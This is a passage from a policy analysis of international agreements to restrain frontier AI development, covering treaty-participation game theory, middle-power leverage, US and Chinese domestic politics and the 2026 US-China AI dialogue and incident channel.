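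Allies have much weaker alternatives. Belfield describes a project without the US that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research, which could help start such a project. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection, so Belfield considers this a distant second best. Most allies would probably join an American project even if they were only consulted. Their right to leave would be worth less once the US had the finished system, so the shutdown switches in MacAskill's draft are more valuable to them than Belfield's promise of consultation.

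China is the hardest to satisfy. Only the consortium clearly offers it a leading part, and a US government that wanted to stay ahead would be unlikely to agree to that. Belfield thinks a joint US–China project is neither feasible nor desirable. MacAskill invites China to join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make joining easier, but the terms are poor for China. It has about 17 percent of the world's people, so if every country were in good standing, its free share of the equity would be about 0.9 percent. In the four-worlds example, the follower needed a benefit worth about 9 percent of a safe win to prefer pausing to racing. Even if China also bought the entire 23 percent of the equity on offer, it couldn't block a major decision that the US and all the other founders supported.

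Bought shares could still weaken the incentive to race, because they pay off when the other side wins. In the RAND example, first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If the loser owned 20 percent of the winner's prize, second place would be worth 4, and the expected gain from accelerating alone would fall from 2.4 to 1.8. That would deter a country that put the shared cost of acceleration at 2. A country that put it at 1 would need a stake of about 47 percent, far above the limit Bostrom suggests. The shares would also have to keep their value after AGI arrived. Bostrom concedes that shareholding would not make America's rivals abandon their programmes today, though it might slow them a little.

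The US and its allies could go ahead without China, but China could still affect the result. Suppose that without any project the US expects benefits worth 50, its allies 10 and China 20. An allied project that raised the US to 55 and its allies to 15 would be worth joining. If it also lowered China to 12, China would have a reason to steal the project's models or sabotage its data centres, and damage worth more than 10 would leave the members worse off overall than with no project. The members could give China benefits worth 8, which would bring it back to 20 and still leave them 2 better off in total. The free equity and cheap access in MacAskill's draft serve this purpose, but China's share of the equity is 0.9 percent and would probably have to be several times larger.

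## Other states: joining, staying out and putting on pressure

Most of the world's 190 or so countries have no frontier AI programme to restrict or to merge into a joint project. They can still join an agreement, stay outside it, or press the US and China to make one. Economists have long modelled how many countries will join a treaty, mainly treaties on environmental problems, and their models usually predict very few. AI differs from those problems in ways that could make an agreement easier or harder to sustain.

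### Why coalitions stay small

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Scott Barrett, 1998) studies self-enforcing agreements, which countries have to uphold themselves because no higher authority can enforce them. A coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten states can each choose to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. Three states acting together would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they wouldn't restrain themselves. Four would each gain 12 and lose 10, leaving each 2 better off. If one of the four left, the other three would stop too, and the state that left would lose its net gain of 2, so none leaves. A fifth state gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it stays out. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater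 than a state's loss from restraint divided by the benefit its restraint gives each state. Here that ratio is 10/3, so the stable number is four.

The four members gain 8 between them and the six outsiders gain 72, a total of 80. If all ten states restrained themselves, the total would be 200. With 20 such states, still only four would join, and the total gain would be a fifth of what was possible.

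Barrett argues that a threat to abandon the treaty if any state leaves is credible only if the remaining members would still want to carry it out, because governments can always meet again and renegotiate. If all ten states signed and believed this threat, each would stay, because it would get 20 inside the treaty and nothing outside. But if one did leave, the other nine could still get 17 each by carrying on, and the state that left would get 27, so the threat is not credible. Four states can make the threat credibly because, if one left, the remaining three would be better off stopping.

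The theory also predicts that the largest coalitions form where they achieve least. If each state's restraint gave every state a benefit of 1 instead of 3, a treaty would need 11 members to be worthwhile. In a world of 11 states, all of them would join, for a total gain of 11. With a benefit of 3, only four would join, but the total gain would be 92. Having many signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much.

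These numbers depend on the model. In an example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, countries choose how much to contribute, and three out of ten join and achieve about 12 percent of the possible gain. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of countries in a stable agreement ranges from none to all.

*Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* by Bård Harstad notes that real environmental treaties have 25 members on average. Many may be this large because they require very little. Harstad offers another explanation for treaties that limit pollution but let each government decide how much to invest in clean technology. If one country stays out, the others expect it to join later, so they sign only a short agreement. Members then invest less, because a country with better technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round. The country that stayed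 out also suffers from the extra pollution, which gives it a reason to join. Harstad therefore recommends that members settle the length of an agreement after they have joined. Finke's fixed first period for an AI agreement would remove this incentive to join if governments announced its length before countries joined.

### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Like many treaties, it had a minimum-participation clause, which prevents a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. The Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals.

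Such a clause can't enlarge a coalition by itself. If the ten states in the example required all ten to ratify and one refused, the other nine would want to change the clause and go ahead without it. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests the clauses mainly help countries coordinate.

Trade measures can change the incentive to join. Suppose each member refuses to trade certain goods with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1:

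| Current members | Outsider's payoff without trade measures | Outsider's payoff with trade measures | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 | 17 |
| 9 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

A coalition could still stall at four members, but once eight states have joined, the other two gain more by joining than by staying out. A minimum-participation clause is now useful, because a treaty that takes effect only with eight members avoids the stage at which outsiders prefer to wait. Full membership raises the total gain from 80 to 200. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes the same change, in which sanctions on outsiders make each country want to join if enough others do.

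The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members in the harmful chemicals and in products that contain them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' work. Rich countries also paid poorer ones' compliance costs, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. When Russia was about to break the rules, members successfully deterred it by hinting that they would restrict its trade.

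The Kyoto Protocol on climate change carried no such threat. The US stayed out, and Canada joined but its emissions were 30 percent above its target in 2005. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could demand a generous new emissions limit before agreeing to take part in that period.

Trade measures explain only part of the Montreal Protocol's success. The benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had acted, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements. An AI pause has neither advantage, because a leading country may expect to lose a great deal by stopping alone and its AI companies have no substitute product ready.

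### Where AI differs

In Barrett's example, every state's restraint is worth the same, but a promise not to train frontier AI models is worth little from a country that couldn't train them anyway. So very few states may need to restrain themselves. That would make cooperation easier, because in Barrett's model two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but three may be too many.

However, one defector may be able to undo the whole benefit. Suppose five states could build superintelligence. Each loses 10 by holding back and gains 15 if all five hold back, but gains nothing if even one goes ahead. No state can free-ride, because leaving would destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy. But holding back is only worthwhile for a state that is more than two-thirds sure the other four will do the same. If each of those four is 90 percent reliable, independently of the others, the chance is 66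 percent, which is just too low. With only four capable states, the chance would be 73 percent, and all of them would hold back. Preventing one more country from acquiring the capability could therefore help the agreement more than getting signatures from 50 countries that never had it.

This assumes that a state gains nothing by racing alone. If it expected to gain more that way than the 5 it gets from mutual restraint, confidence that the others would hold back would no longer be enough to make it hold back too.

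Barrett also argues that a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can deter cheating without further measures, because the worst a cheat can do is act as if it had left. This holds when countries can see what the others are doing. In AI, a country that advances secretly gains a head start that it wouldn't get by leaving openly, so an agreement needs inspections as well as a reason for countries to stay.

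Frontier AI depends on a few specialised goods, which makes trade pressure easier to apply than in climate policy. Nearly every product causes some greenhouse emissions, so a climate treaty might need trade measures on almost everything. Researchers at MIRI argue that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing could enforce a halt without worldwide membership. The US–China-led draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict chip exports to non-members. As with the ozone chemicals, members would have their own reason to carry out the threat, since chips sold to outsiders could power the projects the treaty is meant to stop. But the chip companies would lose sales and would press their governments for exemptions.

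### What middle powers can do

The term "middle powers" has no settled definition, but AI researchers generally use it for economically or diplomatically important countries that don't host a frontier developer. Some have bargaining power of their own. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making equipment, Taiwan and South Korea make chips, the Gulf states have energy and capital, and the European Union has a market that AI companies want to sell to.

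So far, governments have often used such assets to get better access to AI, which does nothing to limit it. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes how the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to become the first international partner in the US Stargate data-centre programme. In return for access to American models, it gave up hope of full technological independence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds subtler methods in South Korea, Singapore and India. These countries delay commitments, align with a larger power on some matters but not others, and try to bridge competing sets of rules. That preserves their freedom to choose, but gives them an interest in having both powers continue to compete for their support.

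*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the same team as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, is more pessimistic. It predicts that middle powers can't compete in a race to superintelligence and that none of them could stop one alone. Countries in the chip supply chain could cause delays, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be vague, and there would be no smaller steps to try first.

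The remaining option, which the team calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of the AI, avoids a devastating war, and respects the ally's sovereignty afterwards. If the superpower has a 50 percent chance of winning and each of the other three conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met, the wager succeeds about 26 percent of the time. That doesn't make it a bad choice for a country acting alone, because a neutral country would face the same risks of war and uncontrolled AI, and the winner might treat it worse. The wager is a poor choice only if middle powers could reduce those risks by acting together.

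The same team has proposed an agreement that would let them try. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would move on to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. They would impose each penalty together so that no country faced retaliation alone. The team hopes that one superpower will eventually join and help to isolate the other.

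The EU and India alone would roughly meet the threshold. But it is based on population and economic output, while the penalties depend on particular goods. Their coalition would include the Dutch equipment makers but not the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea. A threshold based on shares of the chip supply chain would work better, just as Montreal's was based on consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals.

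How large the coalition must be also depends on how much a superpower values AI. Suppose losing all its foreign trade would cost a superpower 100, and a coalition with a fifth of the world economy could impose a loss of 20. A superpower that valued its AI programme at 15 would give in, but one that valued it at 60 would hold out until most of the world had joined. The team accepts that the plan has to start early, because a government that believes superintelligence is close may put up with enormous temporary losses.

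The US could also pressure members one at a time. When a critic raised this, the team replied that heavy penalties for defecting might help, but the plan ultimately needs middle powers to be deeply convinced of the danger. To a government that isn't convinced, the wager looks less bad than a trade war with the US, its protector.

Forethought recommends ways for middle powers to keep some leverage even if superintelligence arrives. They could build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which would become more valuable alongside powerful AI, and nuclear-armed middle powers could make sure they can still retaliate after an attack. Forethought doesn't advise middle powers to build their own frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise concludes that they can't match the US or China across the whole AI industry and shouldn't try to become self-sufficient.

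### Do they have any leverage?

In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers don't understand how quickly AI is advancing and are damaging their position as a result. In other essays, Leicht argues that middle powers have little chance of constraining frontier developers through their own laws. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, enforcing it against American companies is politically risky, and the US government won't let an international body limit AI development at home. Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

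Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, tested part of this critique by examining the rules on general-purpose AI that 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, had in place by the end of July 2026. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as a system's abilities. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding rule requiring developers to have their models evaluated.

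The survey supports Leicht on the present state of the law, but it doesn't measure leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could block an export of chip-making equipment without any law on general-purpose AI. The survey is more useful for judging what these countries could contribute to a treaty. Most of them could watch for dangerous models and report incidents, but would need new powers to stop a developer from offering a model in their market. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement.

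Researchers disagree about whether a large market's rules can change how AI companies behave elsewhere. When the EU tightened its data-protection rules, many companies found it cheaper to apply them worldwide than to run two systems. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI companies can avoid applying EU rules worldwide by selling the same model everywhere and writing extra documents for Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a company wouldn't want to build a separate model for each market. If that's right, the EU can influence how companies make a model safe. But a company that dislikes the rules can leave the European market and continue its research, so restricting market access is a weak way to bring about a pause.

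### When 128 countries have to agree

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks on possible rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The final text leaves open whether any new rules will be binding. The countries argued over a few words until after four in the morning, and Russian objections to the procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

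The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed moving from discussions to negotiations on a set of rules. The proposal failed even though most countries supported work toward a treaty.

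Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions a decade later, and the US, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Suppose 100 countries would accept rules that removed 80 percent of the danger from their own autonomous weapons, but the rest would accept only rules that removed 10 percent. Consensus then produces a 10 percent reduction everywhere. A separate treaty among the 100 does better only if their weapons account for more than an eighth of the total danger. Their share might be smaller than that, because the opponents include some of the largest arms producers.

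The countries that most want limits on frontier AI have almost none of the dangerous systems, so a treaty without the US and China would reduce the danger only if its members could withhold something those two countries needed.

### A club or a universal body

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It is a forum where all member states can discuss non-military AI, but it can't order anyone to stop a training run. In July 2025, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to share AI more widely, especially with developing countries. Those countries would have a reason to join, but the proposal doesn't give China a reason to limit itself.

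Barrett describes a choice between treaties that are "narrow but deep" and ones that are "broad but shallow". A broad treaty can be better when each country's costs fall as more join, as with emission cuts, where each new member leaves factories fewer places to move to. For a limit on frontier training, a narrow start makes more sense, because most of the benefit comes from a few countries and extra negotiators can only weaken the terms.

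But a small club would be hard to justify to other countries. If the US and China cut them off from advanced chips while keeping the best models, those countries could reasonably see the two as a cartel. Barrett thinks sanctions are fair only against countries that free-ride, and that payments to poorer countries helped make the Montreal Protocol's threat of sanctions acceptable. An AI club could offer outsiders cheap access to existing models, a share of the income, or inspectors of their own. The allied projects described earlier include some of these benefits, and a universal forum would be a natural place to negotiate them.

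A universal body could also be useful after a disaster. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. The Dialogue might then provide contacts and procedures that would otherwise take months to set up.

Competing clubs would be more troublesome than a weak universal one. In the example with trade measures, each member's refusal to trade reduced an outsider's payoff by 1, and the treaty could reach all ten states. If a rival group sold outsiders enough of the same goods to halve that loss, even the tenth state would get 22.5 by staying out and only 20 by joining. Members would start to leave, and the coalition would shrink back to four. A chip embargo led by the US alone has the same weakness, which gets worse as China's own chip industry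 grows and can supply more outsiders. If China were a member, it would have a reason to withhold those chips.

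## Domestic politics and the US–China talks of 2026

Other countries can press for limits on frontier AI, but most of its development happens in the US and China. Each of those governments has to satisfy people at home as well as the other side. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at one level and, at the second, with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home whose approval the deal needs. An agreement is possible only if at least one deal lies in both sides' win-sets, meaning the deals that each side could get approved at home.

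### How a difficult Senate can help a negotiator

In a simple model, possible deals lie on a line from 0, the terms China likes best, to 100, the terms the US likes best. If the American negotiator can get any deal from 40 upwards approved at home, and the Chinese negotiator any deal up to 70, then any deal from 40 to 70 is possible. If the two settle at the midpoint of that range, they agree on 55.

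If hostile senators raise the American minimum to 60, only deals between 60 and 70 remain possible, and splitting the difference now gives 65. The American negotiator gains 10 because the Senate is harder to please. But if the senators raise the minimum to 75, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one.

Putnam describes American officials using this tactic in the 1970s, when they repeatedly warned Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. The tactic works only if the other side believes the warning, and every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate.

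Honest uncertainty about what the Senate will accept can also prevent a deal. Suppose China makes one final offer, knowing only that the American minimum is somewhere between 50 and 70, with every value equally likely. China gains more from a deal the further the terms are below 70. An offer of 55 would pass a quarter of the time and an offer of 65 three quarters of the time. China does best on average by offering 60, which fails half the time. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved.

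If senators truthfully announced beforehand the worst terms they would accept, China would offer exactly those terms and the deal would always pass. US negotiators therefore have a reason to keep the minimum vague. One compromise is to let senators follow the talks privately, as the Senate did in 1985 when it set up a group to observe arms control negotiations with the Soviet Union. Negotiators would then learn early which terms the Senate would reject, without revealing the minimum to China.

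### Who has to agree in Washington

Nothing can happen in the talks unless the US president wants it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), and has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. Yet The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that, after meeting Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

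Trump's officials have different priorities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads both the trade negotiations and the AI talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department controls chip exports, and Bessent has played down earlier differences with Lutnick over how tight those controls should be. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accepts a dialogue with China but insists that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

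Trump can overrule the intelligence agencies, but they still have some power over a treaty because senators would ask them whether the US could detect Chinese cheating. A doubtful answer could lead the Senate to reject the treaty, much as the Joint Chiefs' testimony could in the 1950s.

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In 2010 it approved New START, which limited nuclear weapons, by 71 to 26. A president can avoid this vote by making an agreement that needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, or a political commitment that needs no vote at all. The next president can easily drop a political commitment, as Trump did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Presidents are therefore most tempted to use these weaker forms for the deals that are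 hardest to get approved.

To limit AI development, the US would also need legal power over its own companies, whose promises under the White House accord are voluntary. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Use in keeping a promise to China |
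|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Blocking a model already judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Delaying releases, but perhaps not internal training |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Enforcing an agreed pace |

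The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a US–China slowdown would require, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but that doesn't necessarily make a deal with China easier to approve. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and so is Senator Charles Schumer, who called Trump's November summit with Xi and Vladimir Putin "a betrayal of the United States". A senator could vote to regulate OpenAI and still vote against a pact with Xi. A two-thirds majority needs votes from both parties whichever one is in control, and some Republicans might accept a deal from Trump that they would reject from a Democratic president.

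Voters may care more about other parts of the US–China relationship than about AI, since few would notice whether an AI hotline worked. Farmers, by contrast, can see whether Chinese orders arrive. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says that Chinese purchases of farm goods could help Trump politically after Republican losses in agricultural states.

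### Who has to agree in Beijing

Xi doesn't face an independent legislature, because the Communist Party controls the National People's Congress committee that ratifies treaties. This makes a deal easier to approve, but in Putnam's model it also weakens China's bargaining position, because Chinese negotiators can't plausibly claim that lawmakers would reject an offer. Chinese promises are also less reassuring, since nobody at home could easily stop Xi from breaking one.

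The ministries still have their own interests. Vice-Premier He Lifeng handles AI as part of the trade talks. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson repeated this position when asked whether talks with the US were enough. The armed forces would have to carry out any promise about military AI.

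Chinese companies don't all want the same terms either. AI developers would gain from better American chips, but Huawei, which makes competing chips, gains when its customers can't buy from Nvidia.

Advisers at universities influence the government less directly. After the first summit of 2026, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Tsinghua University warned that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, and recommended that the two sides look for red lines both could accept. It also suggested that scholars and retired officers keep talking when officials can't.

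Both governments need officials who can carry out what their leaders promise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. If that's right, a government that wants a stronger agreement later should start by giving its testing agency staff and authority, a step that needs no concession from the other side.

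### Does China mean what it says about safety?

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, that AI brought risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. This is worth taking seriously, partly because a party determined to keep control of the country has an interest in not losing control of AI. China also requires companies to register many public chatbots, which shows that it is willing to restrain its companies, although regulators have been concerned largely with political content.

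But China is behind in AI and would gain from a slowdown, so it would have reason to call for caution even if its leaders thought the danger was exaggerated. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, argues that Beijing's wider aim in May was to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. AI talks could also help Beijing do this.

Statements can't settle whether China is sincere, because an insincere government would probably make them too. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that China is sincere, and that a sincere government would have a 90 percent chance of calling for human control of AI and an insincere one a 70 percent chance. Hearing the call should raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 56 percent. A step that required China to give something up would be much better evidence. For example, if a sincere government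 had a 40 percent chance of admitting foreign evaluators to its leading laboratory and an insincere one had a 5 percent chance, admitting them would raise the estimate from 50 to 89 percent.

By this standard, neither government has shown much sincerity. How much sincerity matters also depends on the agreement. A government that cares only about the penalties will still comply if inspections are good, but when nobody can check a promise, the other side can rely only on the government's real beliefs.

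### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round, but President Biden left office before it took place.

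Biden and Xi did agree on one substantive point, affirming in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It required no inspections, and it's hard to see why either president would have wanted to give up that control.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and four days later China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). AI came up again in July, when Chinese officials reportedly defended their companies' use of outputs from American models.

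On 20 September Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence, after economic topics. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first held within the trade talks. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Trade officials can more easily offer a tariff cut or an export licence in return for a concession on AI, but they know less about testing models.

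At the New York meeting, the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces during a crisis, according to ABC News. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires a vote in Congress.

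Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Bessent has said later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

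### What an incident channel could do

A channel is useful mainly when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent from China disables part of an American power grid, and US officials think there is a 40 percent chance that it was deliberate. China would report a real accident 90 percent of the time, and would falsely claim an accident after half of its attacks. A report would then lower the American estimate to 27 percent. If no report arrived, the estimate would rise to 77 percent, so a channel that officials rarely answer could make a crisis worse.

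This supports the recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* to use the channel regularly outside emergencies and to limit it to technical information. The proposal would make reports voluntary and leave clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state to other channels. This exclusion could be hard to apply because in the first hours, when a message would help most, neither side may know whether an incident was deliberate.

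Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the two countries' regular talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A government may want to cut contact to show anger just when contact would be most valuable. Technical staff might be able to keep exchanging messages if leaders agreed beforehand to exempt their channel from political retaliation.

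### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders talked for about an hour and also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss.

The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI. Xi's remarks in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) are more general. The published accounts of the September and November meetings differ in several ways:

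| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both sides agreed to use | AI |
| Next exchange after September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Wider governance | No move toward global governance | The UN as the main channel |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general | "Human judgment firmly in command", in Bessent's words before the meeting | AI always under human control |

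ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese texts from September side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the date and the name used for the technology. The differences let each government present the deal differently at home. Trump can say China adopted his name for the technology, although China didn't use it in its statement. China can present the talks as a contribution to a UN-centred system that the US rejects.

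The missing sentence about military decisions is more important. In 2024 both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons, so either could quote it back to the other. Bessent is the only source for the broader 2026 understanding, and his account varies. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then spoke only of "major" military actions. A drone attack on a single vehicle might fall under the first version but not the second.

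Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An officer who spends two seconds approving a target chosen by AI is arguably "involved". An inspector might be able to confirm that a weapon has an approval button, but not that officers would use it in a war. Two days after Shenzhen, the US still opposed binding rules at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

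It's unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's in AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Either would satisfy the wording, since the governments promised only to exchange views. The one known result is the understanding that Bessent described, which Trump and Xi could have reached without an expert dialogue.

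### Chips, copying and export licences

Each government can also pressure the other by restricting trade. Three days before Shenzhen, the US tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

The US could relax these controls in exchange for limits on AI. Suppose a limit that preserved the American lead would be worth 20 to the US but would leave China worse off by 10. China would refuse. If the US added chips worth 15 to China, at a loss of 5 to its own security, the US would gain 15 overall and China would gain 5. But if the senators whose votes decided the matter put the security loss at 25, they would reject the deal. A spying controversy at Nvidia probably made such a concession harder to defend in Washington, though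 China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

The offer may also be losing value. According to Bessent, China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. If American chips were worth less than 10 to China, the package in the example would fail even if the Senate approved it.

Selling chips creates a commitment problem as well, because the US couldn't take them back if China broke its promise. China could also use the chips for a secret advance. Renting out computing power would be a safer concession, since the owner can cut off access within minutes. The November rules restrict this access, so the US could offer to restore it for as long as China complied.

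Some experts would keep chips out of the talks. Brookings recommends limiting the dialogue to narrow technical risks, discussing export controls separately, and leaving any red lines until the two sides have built some trust. This protects the incident channel from a dispute over chips. But China would probably want something in return for accepting a limit on AI development, and separate talks make such an exchange harder to arrange.

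Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another source of pressure. Twelve days before the New York talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

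Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports disagreement about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. One American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. If distillation accounts for most of what the follower learns from the leader in Gan's example, a Chinese promise to stop would, if kept, preserve the American lead for much longer than if it accounts for a small part.

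Such a promise would be unusually easy to check, at least in part, because American companies can look for suspicious patterns in the requests their models receive. Nobody would have to inspect a Chinese data centre. Chinese companies could still avoid detection by sending requests through intermediaries or distilling models that anyone can download.

China has begun to create similar bargaining chips. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse.

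China may have proposed the rules partly to have something to give up later. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths (metals used in electronics and weapons) in response to American tariffs, and by September 2026 the US was negotiating to get shipments back to normal. But a government worried about misuse, or about losing valuable technology, might have written the same draft. If China offers to relax the rules in return for American chips, that would favour the first explanation, although China could also trade away rules it had written for other reasons.

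### What the models would have predicted

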